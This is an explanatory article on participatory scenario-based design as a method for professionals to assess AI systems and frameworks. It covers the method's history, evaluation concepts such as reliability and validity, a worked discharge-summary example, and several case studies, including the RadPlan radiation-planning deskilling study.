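# Participatory scenario-based design for assessing AI systems with affected professionals, and its limits as a safety evaluation

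## What is participatory scenario-based design, and where did it come from?

Participatory scenario-based design is a way of designing and judging computer systems. The people who work with a system write short stories about its use, then reason from those stories about what should change. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which seven cancer-care professionals wrote a story set six months after a hospital adopted an AI tool for planning radiation treatment. In the story, a junior planner has stopped drawing up alternatives and approves whatever the tool proposes first. The group then took a list of questions and safeguards meant to protect clinicians' skills, applied it to the story, and discussed whether a working clinic could use it.

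A scenario is a short, concrete story of people using an AI system, with a setting, actors, events and an outcome. Affected professionals, people whose skilled work an AI system changes, write the scenarios. A framework is a list of questions, warning signs and safeguards meant to guide how people design or use a system. To "assess" here has the narrower meaning of judging a system or framework by working through scenarios that its users wrote. The seven participants judged the framework by reasoning about a case they had invented from experience. They did not run the planning tool on a set of test patients and count its errors.

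The method combines two older traditions. It takes the belief that workers should have a say in the design of their tools from participatory design, and the practice of designing around stories from scenario-based design.

### Trade unions and the fear of deskilling

Participatory design, in which the people who will use a system or be affected by it take part in decisions about it, grew out of projects that researchers ran with Scandinavian trade unions in the 1970s. The unions feared that computers would replace their members or make their jobs less skilled. Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues (2025) recount in *Participatory AI* that employers had been automating routine factory and office work for some time, but automation was now reaching work that required training or craftsmanship, as well as nursing and other care work.

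In one early project, researchers worked with the local clubs of the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union instead of studying them from outside. In the 1980s the Utopia project developed hands-on design methods that let workers try out a proposed way of working before anyone built it. The Florence project, from the same period, worked with nurses to give them a say in how hospitals computerised their work.

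These researchers held that designers had to learn how people actually did their jobs while workers learned what the technology could do, which they called mutual learning. They also held that employers and employees had conflicting interests that good analysis would not remove. The North American version of participatory design was broader and tamer. It brought in managers and executives as "stakeholders" and often confined itself to single features of a product. The cancer workshop, which had a hospital administrator among its seven members, has elements of both versions.

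Elmqvist and colleagues want to revive the Scandinavian tradition for AI, which they describe as automating intellectual work where earlier machines automated physical work. Their own history of the tradition includes disputes over office work and nursing in the 1970s, so the parallel with AI is closer than that contrast suggests. The parallel is weaker when it comes to who controls the technology. A union club could press the employer who was installing a system, but a hospital that buys an AI tool from an outside company has much less to bargain over, and so do its staff. Elmqvist and colleagues concede that the dominance of large technology companies helps explain why participatory design has so far had little to do with complex AI systems.

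### Stories and claims analysis

The standard early book on scenario-based design is a 1995 collection edited by John Carroll, a researcher in human-computer interaction. Carroll argued that users can understand and discuss a story more readily than a log of actions, because a story describes work at the level they experience it. He developed the approach further with Mary Beth Rosson, and software firms took it up quickly. The textbook chapter *Scenario-Based Usability Engineering* cites a study of 15 software companies in northern Europe, all of which used some form of scenario technique, mostly to develop and analyse prototypes. The companies found scenarios especially useful for getting a team to agree well enough to proceed and for keeping a new system consistent with the previous one, but neither of these shows whether a system is safe.

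Claims analysis is the part of the approach closest to evaluation. A claim is a hypothesis about how a design feature will affect the user's activity. The analyst picks out the features that matter in a scenario and lists the likely good and bad effects of each on the people in it.

Suppose a hospital's prescribing screen fills in the usual adult dose of a drug. In the story, a doctor near the end of a night shift prescribes the drug for a child who weighs 20 kilograms. The default saves typing and prevents decimal-point slips, but the tired doctor may accept a number that nobody chose for this patient. With the trade-off written down, the designer can look for a change that keeps most of the benefit, such as leaving the field blank when the patient is a child. The designer then retells the story with the new screen, because a blank field will have bad effects of its own.

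This procedure can show that doctors might accept the wrong dose if someone in the room thinks of that possibility, but it cannot show how often they would. The practical reason for combining the two traditions is that a doctor who has worked nights may list bad effects that would not occur to a software designer.

### Other meanings of "scenario-based"

Engineers who test self-driving cars also use the phrase, but they mean something quite different. Their scenario is a fixed set of conditions, such as a pedestrian stepping out at a given distance from a car moving at a given speed. Fixed conditions are useful because the engineers can run the same scenario repeatedly, on several versions of the software, and score the result each time.

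Corporate planners use "scenario" in another sense. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) describes a small set of contrasting scenarios, each a plausible future in which an organisation may have to operate. Planners test a strategy against each one. The French government, the RAND Corporation and the US military took up scenario planning in the 1950s, and the oil company Royal Dutch Shell brought it into business in the 1970s. A scenario assessment uses stories on a smaller scale, in which particular people use a particular system at work and something goes well or badly. The writers may revise the story as they talk.

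### A decade of scenarios in computing research

This muddle of terms makes the research hard to count. The best attempt is *Scenarios in Computing Research*, a 2025 systematic review by Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues. They searched the digital library of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society for computing, for papers from January 2015 to January 2025 that used scenarios to explore the future effects of new technology. The search returned 555 records. They excluded 436 based on the title and abstract, including 183 that were not about building scenarios, often because they described test conditions such as those for self-driving cars. They read the remaining 119 in full and excluded another 60, which left 59.

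Of the 59 papers, 21 were mainly about AI, and all but one of those appeared in 2022 or later. Barnett and colleagues sorted the whole set by main purpose:

- gathering the needs and values of stakeholders (22 papers)
- helping marginalised groups to imagine technological futures (12)
- provoking ethical reflection (10)
- anticipating threats and risks (10)
- exploring how people perceive novel technologies (5)

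Anticipating threats is the purpose closest to a safety evaluation, and only four of those ten papers dealt with AI, all from 2024. So the research that directly supports using scenarios this way is recent and limited. There is probably more of it than the count suggests, because the search didn't cover medical and social-science journals. Barnett and colleagues also excluded seven papers that aimed to improve the features of an existing product, and the same rule could easily exclude a workshop about a tool already in use.

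They also graded each paper by how much power the participants had, using the four-level scale from *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023). That scale derives in part from Sherry Arnstein's 1969 "ladder" of citizen participation, which runs from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top.

| Level | What participants do, as Barnett and colleagues define it | Papers |
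|---|---|---|
| Consult | Rank, comment on or choose among options | 21 |
| Include | Alter options that the researchers first created | 13 |
| Collaborate | Help to create the material, with less authority than the researchers | 17 |
| Own | Co-design everything and have authority over the outcome | 5 |

In the three remaining papers, the researchers wrote and evaluated the scenarios alone. By these definitions, participants help create the material only at the "collaborate" and "own" levels, which account for 22 of the 59 papers. Experts wrote the scenarios in 19 of the 21 "consult" papers, so most of that group falls outside participatory scenario-based design as defined here. The cancer workshop belongs under "collaborate" because the participants wrote the story, but the researchers set the exercise and brought the framework.

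The boundaries between levels are less clear than they appear in the table. Delgado and colleagues give deliberation about ready-made policy options as an example of "include", while Barnett and colleagues give nearly the same activity as an example of "consult". The review may therefore place some papers a level lower than the scale's creators would have. This has little effect on the overall finding, since Delgado and colleagues also found that most of the 80 participatory AI projects they examined only consulted people.

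### What a good evaluation needs

Evaluators distinguish two kinds of assessment. Formative evaluation is meant to improve something, and summative evaluation is meant to decide whether it is good enough. A driving instructor who tells a learner to check the mirror earlier is doing formative evaluation, while the examiner who later passes or fails the learner is doing summative evaluation. An instructor's occasional mistake does little harm because there will be another lesson, but an examiner who wrongly passes a learner puts a bad driver on the road.

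Reliability is the degree to which repeating an assessment, or changing the assessors, gives the same result. If one examiner would pass a learner and a colleague in the back seat would fail the same drive, the test is unreliable. Researchers often measure agreement between two raters with a statistic called Cohen's kappa, which allows for the agreement that luck alone would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

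Here p_o is the share of cases on which the raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. If two raters agree on 97% of cases and chance would give 50%, kappa is 0.47 divided by 0.5, or 0.94. Barnett and colleagues report the same value for two of their authors deciding which abstracts to keep, after several practice rounds of 50 papers each. One author then screened the remaining 355 alone. This value does not cover the sorting into purposes and levels, for which three authors discussed the definitions until they agreed. Agreement after discussion is weaker evidence of reliability than agreement between people who worked separately.

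Validity is the degree to which an assessment supports the conclusion someone draws from it. A written quiz on road signs may be perfectly reliable, in that every marker would give a learner the same score, and still be poor evidence that the learner can handle a car on ice. The same quiz is good evidence that the learner knows the signs, so validity depends on the conclusion as well as the test.

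Ecological validity is the degree to which the conditions of a test resemble those of real use. A driving test in rush-hour traffic has more of it than one in an empty car park. People who know the work can make scenarios more realistic by including its interruptions, shortcuts and office politics. But the conditions of a workshop still differ from those of real use, because participants have time to think that a tired doctor at a prescribing screen does not.

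### From designing systems to judging them

Scenario-based design already included evaluation in 1995, when Carroll listed evaluation and testing among ten roles for scenarios in software development. He reasoned that a system has to be judged against the tasks it is supposed to support. In claims analysis, however, designers used these judgments to inform the next version of the design.

Professionals affected by an AI system often have no next version to help design. Elmqvist and colleagues note that most participatory work on AI comes late, after developers have made the main design decisions. Delgado and colleagues examined 80 projects and found that all of them let participants shape the user interface, but only eight let them influence the model itself. Staff who first see a system when it is nearly finished or already installed can still say how it affects their work and what rules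 should govern its use, so much of their remaining role is assessment.

People also began using the method to test frameworks, such as a list of questions for hospital managers. A developer can run an AI model on ten thousand test questions, but somebody has to try a list like this on a case. An invented case is inexpensive, harms no patient and exposes no confidential record. It also makes abstract advice easier to discuss. Barnett and colleagues quote a participant in an earlier scenario study, from 2024, who had used many AI ethics tools and said that clients hated how abstract the tools were.

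Corporate planning shows how scenarios can fail outsiders who rely on them. Chermack and colleagues summarise a study of the climate scenarios that 24 large Australian companies published in their reports. Most of the companies gave little detail on how they had built the scenarios or what they had assumed, and their methods varied so much that investors could hardly compare the companies. A loosely built scenario can still start a useful discussion inside a company, but an investor choosing between companies needs a more carefully built one, as does a regulator deciding whether to approve an AI system.

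Ehsan and colleagues call their exercise an assessment of the framework's "effectiveness", which is a summative term, but much of the participants' feedback was formative. They said which parts gave them a useful shared language, worried that the new routines would lapse, and suggested ways to build them into existing work. The participants envisioned the good outcomes at the end of the cancer-care story, and nobody had observed them in a clinic.

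## How is an assessment carried out, step by step?

Scenario assessments have no standard protocol. The nine steps below combine practices from several studies, few of which included every step. Most sessions last an hour or two and need a facilitator, a small group and a way to record what people say.

1. Decide what to judge. This may be an AI model, a product built on one, a framework, or a workplace's plan for using any of them. A group that has to judge a chatbot's answers will suggest better answers. The same people might say, if anyone asked, that a human should be answering. Organisers need to settle beforehand whether "don't use it" is a permitted conclusion.

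2. Recruit by role. The organisers list the jobs that the system will change and look for someone from each, including people who deal with its output later, such as the pharmacist who receives a prescription. A lot depends on who sends the invitations, because a manager who chose the system will tend to think of colleagues who like it.

3. Introduce the system and its known limits. If the demonstration contains only successes, participants will find failures harder to imagine. Sun, Agarwal and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Explainability of Generative AI for Code through Scenario-based Design*, held nine workshops with 43 software engineers about AI tools that write code. For one demonstration they picked a program that the AI had translated into another programming language with a subtle bug, and the facilitator pointed it out. An example like this helps people to think about failure,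 though it probably also steers them towards failures of the same kind.

4. Have participants write scenarios from their own work. The main choice is who writes the first draft. A blank page is slow and puts some people off, while a draft by the researchers brings in the researchers' idea of what matters. It also helps to record where each story came from. *SAFE-Teen* (2026), a test of chatbots in mental-health conversations with teenagers, uses a form on which clinicians state whether a scenario comes from one case, several cases combined, a common pattern or their imagination. Some researchers collect scenarios by online survey, which reaches more people but gives them nobody to discuss the stories with.

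5. Walk through each scenario and mark where things break down. The group reads the story slowly and stops wherever somebody could have prevented the harm. How far the facilitator pushes matters here, because "the AI got it wrong" is usually the first explanation and seldom the whole one.

6. Apply the system or framework. With a live system, participants type in what the person in the story would type and read the result. With a framework, they ask which of its questions or safeguards would have caught each breakdown. If the real system is absent, they have to guess how it would behave, and this affects the evidence more than any other choice on the list.

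7. Record judgements. People should write theirs down before the discussion starts, since a group can easily settle on the view of whoever speaks first. The form of the question matters too. Sun and colleagues gave each engineer up to three votes for the most important questions about the AI, which produced a ranking. A ranking doesn't tell anyone whether the system is acceptable.

8. Analyse the transcripts. Analysts label passages by topic, a process called coding, and group the labels into themes. A lone analyst may find the themes they expected, so a second should code some of the material separately.

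9. Return the results to the participants. They can correct misreadings and learn what will change. This works much better if somebody with the power to change the system has to come and answer them.

### An invented example: six nurses and a discharge summary

In this invented example, a hospital is considering an AI tool that drafts discharge summaries from the electronic record. A discharge summary tells a patient's family doctor what happened in hospital and which medicines the patient should now take. A junior doctor would check and sign each draft, and a nurse would go through it with the patient.

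The hospital asks six nurses whether their ward could use the tool safely, and agrees in advance that they may answer no. They are two newly qualified nurses, a ward sister, a night nurse, an agency nurse and the nurse who coordinates discharges. A facilitator from another hospital shows them two good drafts and one that omits a follow-up appointment. The facilitator explains that the tool reads the doctors' typed notes and the list of medicines from admission, but cannot read the drug chart, which is in a separate computer system.

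Each nurse then spends fifteen minutes writing a story. The discharge coordinator combines two real cases:

> It is ten to five on a Friday. Mrs Okafor, who is 78, is going home after a chest infection. On her second day in hospital, the doctors paused ramipril, her blood-pressure tablet, because her kidneys were not working well. They want her family doctor to repeat a blood test before she restarts it. The AI's draft lists ramipril among the medicines to continue. The junior doctor has seven more summaries to sign, and this one reads well, so he signs it and leaves for the emergency department. Lena, the nurse, goes through the list with Mrs Okafor's daughter. She has a feeling that somebody stopped the ramipril, but she would have to find the doctor to change the summary. The ambulance crew is waiting and another patient needs the bed, so she leaves the list as it is. At home, the daughter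 puts the ramipril back in her mother's pill box. Eight days later, Mrs Okafor is in hospital again with her kidneys failing.

The nurses notice the error in the draft, as a software developer probably would, but they spend longer on Lena. She suspects the error but cannot quickly act on it, because only doctors can edit a summary on this ward. The nurses mark two breakdowns: the tool presents a paused medicine as a current one, and the person most likely to notice cannot delay the discharge.

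The facilitator now enters a made-up record for Mrs Okafor into a test copy of the tool and asks for five drafts. Four correctly list the ramipril as paused by the doctors, based on a typed note. The fifth lists it as continuing. This shows that the error can happen, but five drafts are too few to show reliably how often. One failure in five is consistent with a true failure rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 72% (the 95% confidence interval), and that range applies only to this one patient's record.

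Each nurse writes down a judgement. Five write that the ward should not use the tool for medicines as it stands. The agency nurse disagrees, arguing that tired doctors make the same mistake when they type summaries themselves and that nobody has counted how often. The others have no answer to this but don't change their minds, and the facilitator records the objection alongside the majority view.

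The group then turns the judgement into a requirement:

> The supplier must connect the tool to the drug chart. If a medicine is on the admission list but not on the current chart, the draft must show it under "stopped or paused", with the reason and any plan to restart it. If the tool cannot find the reason, it must leave a blank that the doctor has to fill in before signing. A nurse discharging a patient must be able to put the summary on hold.

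Two analysts code the recording separately and write a short report saying that the nurses "distrust the tool". The nurses read it at a meeting two weeks later and ask for a correction. They would happily use the tool for the account of the hospital stay, but they object to the medicines list. At the same meeting, the hospital's head of digital services gives a date for the drug-chart connection and says that the hold button will have to wait for the next contract. In the meantime, the hospital could count how often the error occurs across several hundred past discharges, which would turn the story into a scored test.

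### Imagined and observed behaviour

Mrs Okafor's story mixes claims about the ward with claims about the software. The nurses know from experience that the doctor would be hard to find on a Friday afternoon, and they are more reliable on such points than the supplier. But they did not know what the tool would do with a paused medicine. Until the facilitator ran it, that part of the story was a hypothesis, useful mainly for suggesting what to check.

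The wrong draft shows only how that version of the model responded to those instructions and that record, and the supplier may replace the model next month. A session in which nothing goes wrong is even weaker evidence, because six people can try only a few cases in an afternoon.

Some evidence falls between the two. Sun and colleagues generated real output before the workshop and showed it to their engineers. The output contained a genuine bug, but the researchers had chosen the example partly for that reason, so it did not show how common such bugs were. Professionals who already use a system can also describe what they remember of its behaviour. Their memories cover far more cases than a workshop could, but people remember striking failures better than routine successes, and they cannot remember errors they never noticed.

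The four methods below differ in all these respects. *Seamful XAI* used an imaginary system, Sociotechnical Challenge Modeling drew on memories of real ones, and PolicyPad and the Kwanele workshops presented participants with a live model.

### Seamful XAI

"XAI" stands for explainable AI, research on helping people understand why an AI system produced a particular result. *Seamful XAI* (Ehsan, Liao and colleagues, 2022) defines a "seam" as a mismatch between what designers assumed about a system's use and what happens when people use it. In the paper's example, a bank's lending software rejects Ahmed, a good customer with four active loans. The bank last updated the software in 2020, when customers could have at most three loans, but the rules have allowed five since 2021. Nadia, the loan officer, sees only a list of the factors the software considered, and nothing on the list looks wrong.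 If she knew about the outdated limit, she could ask for a manual review.

The researchers developed the lending story and its characters over nine conversations with six loan officers. They then took 43 participants through the exercise, one at a time, in video calls averaging 65 minutes. The exercise did not involve running any lending software, because the software in the story was fictional.

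Each participant began with a breakdown, such as loan officers relying too heavily on the AI. The facilitator then asked how the developers could cause it on purpose. Engineers in high-risk fields such as nuclear power use the same technique, because people find it easier to work towards a failure than to list everything that might cause one. Participants looked for causes in six stages of the system's life, from data collection to updates and maintenance, and wrote down each seam as a contrast between expectation and reality. Finally, they decided which seams to show the loan officer. Each one shown had to help the officer act on the AI's recommendation, argue against it or adapt it.

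Participants produced 85 seams and chose to show 47, of which 35 concerned the system after deployment. Seventeen participants chose the most popular breakdown, over-reliance on the AI and the loss of skill that might follow. The researchers had supplied four sample breakdowns, and their chart sorts all the seams under four breakdowns, so most participants probably picked from the list. The figure is therefore not a reliable measure of what worries people most.

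Only five of the 43 participants were loan officers. The others were mostly product managers, designers, data scientists and researchers. Ehsan and colleagues saw no obvious difference between job roles in the number or type of seams. This is weak evidence that affected professionals have little special to contribute, because five people are too few to reveal a difference and everyone had already seen examples that came from loan officers' experience.

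The researchers interviewed the participants straight afterwards and asked them to apply the method to a product from their own field. All of them managed it, though only one had heard of seams before. Reactions were enthusiastic, and one participant, the product manager whose clients hated abstract ethics tools, called the exercise the next leap beyond risk assessments. So people can learn the method in about an hour and tend to like it. The study did not examine whether the seams they found exist in any real lending system. One participant wanted to know what share of the AI's decisions each seam affected, to decide which to tackle first, but the system was imaginary, so no such figure existed. The researchers describe their findings as "formative rather than evaluative".

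### Sociotechnical Challenge Modeling

In *Sociotechnical Challenge Modeling*, Reinmund, Kunze and Jirotka applied their method in two English organisations that were using machine-learning tools or preparing to. The tools made predictions or analysed data rather than generating text. Of the 26 participants, ten worked for an adult social services department in the East of England and sixteen belonged to a primary care network (a group of local health practices) in the South West.

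The participants worked with a deck of eleven cards. Each card named a problem from the researchers' earlier work, such as "disrupted workflows" or "data restrictions", and had an example and some questions on the back. Participants discussed how the problem might arise in their own project and placed the card on a chart of severity against likelihood. They then planned countermeasures for the problems they had rated both severe and likely. This is a borderline case of scenario assessment because the researchers wrote the examples and the participants adapted them to their own project in conversation.

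The social services group discussed all eleven cards in 105 minutes. The health group, whose members had less time, discussed three cards in 47 minutes and never reached the countermeasures. One health group member said afterwards that the first activity alone had "got everyone riled up and then went away".

At the health site, one of the people responsible for the deployment sat down for the first time with clinicians who were using the tool, and was surprised by how much they criticised it. The clinicians spoke from experience, without needing to imagine anything, and the workshop gave them an occasion to do so. At the social services site, two participants later reported discussing the countermeasures in other meetings.

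The rating chart worked badly. The researchers had labelled the ends of each axis "high" and "low", and participants weren't sure whether they could put a card in between. They also disagreed about what severity meant. A data scientist said some people might have thought of the project's success and others of the organisation's reputation. Neither is harm to the person receiving care, so anyone who took the chart as a safety ranking could be badly misled.

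The director of the social services department liked being given ready-made problems on cards in the first half of the workshop, after too many workshops that began with a blank sheet of paper. The director complained, however, that choosing countermeasures from the researchers' list in the second half "stifled any kind of wider creative thinking". Reinmund and colleagues have since changed the second half so that participants think of their own solutions before they see the list, but they have not yet tried the new version in a workshop.

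Their evaluation was a field experiment in which they observed both sessions and interviewed eleven participants about whether the method was useful and easy to use. Nine of the eleven came from social services, and the other two, from the health site, were not frontline clinicians. Using real projects gave the study more ecological validity than an exercise about a fictional bank. But without a control group, it cannot show that using the cards revealed more than an ordinary two-hour meeting would have. The lead researcher also ran the workshops and had long-standing relationships with both organisations, which the researchers acknowledge probably influenced how people took part.

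### PolicyPad

*PolicyPad* (Feng, Kuo and colleagues, 2025) came out of 15 weeks spent observing nine mental-health experts who were working with OpenAI on rules for how a model should respond to questions about mental health. Sample conversations helped the experts a great deal. One psychologist noticed the same mistake in several conversations and concluded that it needed a rule. But the experts had no model that followed their draft rules, so they could not find out what the rules did. One worried that a sensible-looking rule "may have an unanticipated consequence you don't realize".

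The researchers built PolicyPad, a shared document in which a group writes a policy, meaning a set of rules for a model's behaviour. A chatbot beside the document receives the current draft as its instructions. An expert can change a rule, rerun a sample conversation and see at once whether the answer improves. Experts can also continue a conversation to see where it leads, or write a new one.

Ten mental-health experts and twelve legal experts tried PolicyPad in eight groups of two to four. In a 90-minute session, each group had 25 minutes to write one part of a policy with PolicyPad and 25 minutes to write another part with a simpler tool, which had the shared document and the chatbot but no built-in scenarios. The researchers wrote five starting conversations for each task using published collections of realistic cases, so the experts could only add their own stories to these.

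The rules participants wrote were often specific. One legal group wanted the chatbot to answer "what can I do" questions and refer "what should I do" questions to a lawyer. Another wanted it to ask where the user lived before giving a full answer, because the law varies by location.

To compare the tools, the researchers counted how many rules were new relative to the published policies of OpenAI and Anthropic and to principles from an earlier study with lawyers. An AI model screened the rules, and two researchers made the final decisions. The groups wrote 40 new rules with PolicyPad (51.9% of their total) and 10 with the simpler tool (18.2%). Judging novelty was partly subjective, as the two researchers agreed with a kappa of only 0.41 before discussing their differences.

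Some of the extra novelty may have come from the AI that suggested rules in PolicyPad. When a group edited one of the chatbot's answers, the software suggested a rule that would produce answers like the edited one, and the experts accepted every suggestion. The simpler tool did not suggest rules.

A new rule is not necessarily a good one, either. Experts who rated other groups' policies gave both tools' policies a typical score of 4 out of 5, both for covering important considerations and for how much the experts agreed with them. Participants also rarely challenged one another directly, and Feng and colleagues suspect this was because they were new collaborators being polite.

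With the live model, experts could see answers change as they edited the rules, which closed the gap that had frustrated the earlier experts. But the model was Meta's Llama 3.3, a stand-in for commercial chatbots, and the experts judged its behaviour by eye on a handful of conversations. A company that adopted the rules would still have to check whether its own model followed them.

### The Mozilla and Kwanele workshops

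Kwanele, a South African non-profit now called Gender Rights in Tech, supports survivors of gender-based violence. Its staff helped people individually over WhatsApp but could not be available at all hours, so it developed a chatbot, Zuzi, to explain legal rights and direct people to services. Zuzi runs on an adapted version of OpenAI's GPT-4. Between November 2023 and February 2024, Kwanele assessed Zuzi with the Mozilla Foundation and the research institute Data & Society.

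Data & Society's *Pilot 2 Case Report* (2025) lists 27 participants, including eight social workers and service providers, six survivors, seven AI researchers and students, and two members of the police. They met online for two two-hour workshops in English.

In the first workshop described in *Evaluating LLMs Through a Federated, Scenario-Writing Approach* (Mozilla Foundation, 2024), participants did not use the chatbot, Zuzi. Small groups worked on five scenarios about a fictional survivor and imagined what she would ask and which answers would help her most. The facilitators then added an unexpected event to each story and asked what could go wrong. In the second workshop, participants invented their own characters and tried out their stories on Zuzi. This order is good because people who have already thought about what a helpful answer would contain are less likely to accept whatever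 the chatbot gives them. The fictional characters also let participants draw on experiences of violence without presenting them as their own.

Participants who used the live chatbot found that it sometimes repeated itself or gave irrelevant answers, and that it struggled with local slang. It also told users not to share personal details and then asked for their location. Participants identified other problems from their knowledge of survivors' lives. An abuser might read the conversation on a shared phone or notice that the survivor was using the phone more. Advice to "talk to someone you trust" could sound condescending to a survivor who had nobody to trust. Data & Society reports both kinds of problem together, but they call for different follow-up. A developer can quickly reproduce the contradictory privacy messages, but testing the model would not reveal who else has access to a survivor's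 phone.

Kwanele invited the participants from its own community, and its staff led the small groups. This probably brought in survivors whom an outside researcher could not have reached. But participants were also criticising a chatbot in front of the organisation that made it, which may have softened what they said.

The workshops produced objectives for monitoring the chatbot in use, such as checking whether it made its limits clear. Nobody evaluated the method separately. Both published accounts come from the organisers, who did not compare the workshops with another way of finding faults. After 18 months of pilots, Data & Society nevertheless wrote a guide to this kind of consultation for organisations without large technical teams.

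Some participants had doubted whether AI was the right tool for survivors at all. Kwanele mainly wanted feedback that its developers could use to improve the model. It promised to correct some content, review how Zuzi handled regional questions and look into asking for less location data, but it made no formal changes during the assessment.

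## What did one hospital study establish with this method?

Ehsan and colleagues spent a year following clinicians who used the planning tool and built a framework with them. The seven cancer-care professionals who wrote about a junior planner approving whatever the AI proposed joined only at the end of the study, after this work. The fieldwork is good evidence that some clinicians worried about losing skills, but the evidence that the framework would help them is much weaker.

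### A year with an AI treatment planner

Radiation treatment kills tumour cells but can also damage the healthy tissue around them, and one oncologist said that mistakes in the field cannot be undone. A dosimetrist plans the treatment to concentrate the dose on the tumour, a medical physicist looks after the machines, and a radiation oncologist directs the patient's care.

The AI tool, which the researchers call RadPlan, drafts a plan for staff to review and adjust. A hospital system with five sites in North America bought it from an outside company, and the researchers followed its first twelve months of routine use. They worked with 42 people: 15 oncologists, 12 physicists, 7 dosimetrists and 8 administrators. They held 24 interviews and 5 workshops, and in 52 "think-aloud" sessions they watched staff work and explain what they were doing.

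By the hospital's usual measures, RadPlan was a success. Planning was 15% faster, and the plans were slightly better. But after a few months some clinicians became uneasy. A senior oncologist who used to sense when something was wrong with a complex plan said, "My intuition is rusting." The researchers observed a dosimetrist who normally drew up three or four plans by hand but stopped at one or two after seeing the AI's version. Her plans were still acceptable, so the change didn't appear in any of the hospital's figures. One administrator asked what the problem was if everything looked good.

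If RadPlan's first plan is as good as a dosimetrist's third, drawing up alternatives may waste time. Even sceptical staff thought it rational to trust RadPlan on routine cases, but one senior oncologist ignored its plan for a patient with unusual anatomy. The researchers were more concerned about less experienced staff, who sometimes trusted it on complex cases too. A loss of skill would matter most when RadPlan was wrong or unavailable.

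Ehsan and colleagues describe a decline in three stages. "Asymptomatic effects", such as the missing alternatives, lead to "chronic harms", such as lost skill, and then to "identity commoditization", in which specialists feel like interchangeable supervisors of a machine. The researchers observed the first stage directly, but their evidence of lost skill is mostly self-reported. By the ninth month, at least three dosimetrists said they had become slower at planning by hand.

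The researchers also asked "a couple of dosimetrists" to plan a case without the AI. The dosimetrists managed it but took longer than they used to. The paper reports no times for this exercise or from before RadPlan arrived, so we can't tell how much slower they were.

After clinicians raised concerns during the year, the researchers also changed the tool by adding a display that showed who had altered a plan, when and why. Clinicians said that seeing colleagues overrule the AI made them less inclined to follow it blindly. The later interviews therefore describe RadPlan with this safeguard in place, and skills might have faded faster without it.

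### Sense, contain, recover

The framework took shape in the five fieldwork workshops. It has nine starter questions, three each for workers, developers and the organisation. Workers ask which of their skills might fade and how they would notice that they were trusting the AI too much. Developers ask how the system will show its uncertainty. Managers ask what staff will do with the time saved and how someone can overrule the AI without being penalised.

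The questions support a routine that Ehsan and colleagues call sense, contain, recover. Sensing means watching for early signs of trouble, such as three plans in a row approved without proper review. To contain the problem, a colleague might review the case with the AI switched off. Recovery means rebuilding the skill through practice. A few clinicians had already found their own ways to do this. One planned at least one case a week without RadPlan, and another ran a weekly bet in which the team guessed the tool's output and the closest guess won a coffee.

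The framework is also meant to protect jobs. Clinicians feared staff cuts and felt unable to confront management, so they wanted records that would meet the hospital's quality requirements and prove that it needed its specialists. One oncologist said that in one month the new display had revealed 23 breaches of dose limits that the AI had missed. According to the paper, the team used such records to prevent a staff reduction. Ehsan and colleagues consider this double purpose a strength, and it may well be one for the staff, but it makes approval of the framework harder to interpret, because clinicians could value it for protecting jobs even if it did nothing for anyone's skills.

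### Two workshops, two stories

The first assessment workshop brought together three oncologists, two physicists, a dosimetrist and an administrator, all new to the study. In their story, the junior planner is a dosimetrist called Ben. Dr Perez, a senior oncologist, feels that her "sixth sense" for weak plans is fading. Dr Chen, the head of department, hears that the team is treating more patients but finding the work less meaningful. Using the framework's questions, the group identified instant approval of borderline plans and approvals with no written reasons as two warning signs.

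The second workshop had five software developers, three user-experience researchers and two engineering managers, all familiar with AI-assisted programming. Their story is about a company that uses an AI tool to write part of its billing system. The code for calculating tax passes its tests but rounds pennies the wrong way. Evan, a junior engineer, adds it to the product without review, and Priya, a senior colleague, finds the error late while checking logs. The group wanted to reserve critical financial code for humans and have two people review suspicious changes without the AI. It also proposed the prompt "Why is this safe?" and monthly practice coding by hand.

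Participants in both workshops said the framework's shared language helped them raise concerns with managers. To stop the new routines from lapsing, they suggested tracking practice sessions on existing quality dashboards, rotating the role of "craft champion", and regularly discussing a case in which someone had overruled the AI. One engineer warned that the routines would fail if they became a formality.

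This is reasonable evidence that people in two quite different jobs could understand the framework, apply it to a case and find it useful. The paper doesn't report how many of the 17 held each view, so the approval may not have been unanimous. The workshops could not show that the framework prevents skill loss, because nobody put the measures into practice or tested anyone's skill, and no comparison group worked on the same problems without the framework.

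### A scenario that contains its own answer

Another problem with a larger study of the same kind is that the framework would almost certainly find something. It is meant to detect people drifting into uncritical use of AI, and both stories begin with people who have already drifted.

Suppose a doctor writes a guide to diagnosing appendicitis and asks colleagues to test it on an imaginary patient. If they invent a patient with appendicitis, the guide will probably give the right answer, and they may rightly say it is clear and easy to follow. But they can't tell whether it is accurate unless they also test it on patients whose stomach pain has another cause.

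The proposed measures have the same circularity. All four of the hospital group's ideas closely match ideas in the framework or the discussions that produced it:

| What the hospital group proposed | What the framework or fieldwork already contained |
|---|---|
| A list of complex cases that need human judgement | A "do-not-automate" list |
| Monthly planning drills without the AI | Regular planning drills without the AI |
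| A red dot to flag instant approvals | Instant approvals as a warning sign |
| A second clinician to review high-risk plans | Confirmation by two people |

The published framework may also have borrowed from the new group. It lists AI-written code accepted without edits as a warning sign, and that idea seems unlikely to have come from a radiation clinic. But the clinicians had proposed the drills and the "do-not-automate" list in their fourth fieldwork workshop, before the assessment. When the new group proposed them too, it showed that the framework's ideas had been understood, but it wasn't independent evidence that they were good.

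A harder test might show that the red dot raises many false alarms. In an invented example, a clinic approves 1,000 plans a year, 10 of which have a serious flaw. Staff approve 300 plans almost instantly, most of them routine, but 6 of the flawed plans are among them. An alert on every instant approval would catch 6 of the 10 flaws, but 294 of the 300 alerts would be false, and staff might soon click through the alerts as well. In the fieldwork, staff approved routine plans quickly because they thought it sensible, which is a reason to expect false alarms. The hospital group meant the alert for borderline plans, which would help if the software could identify them.

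The billing story has a different weakness. It gives no reason to prefer the framework to standard engineering practice, because mandatory review of financial code or a better test would have caught the rounding error. The group took the error as a sign of fading skill, but Evan may never have learned how tax rounding works.

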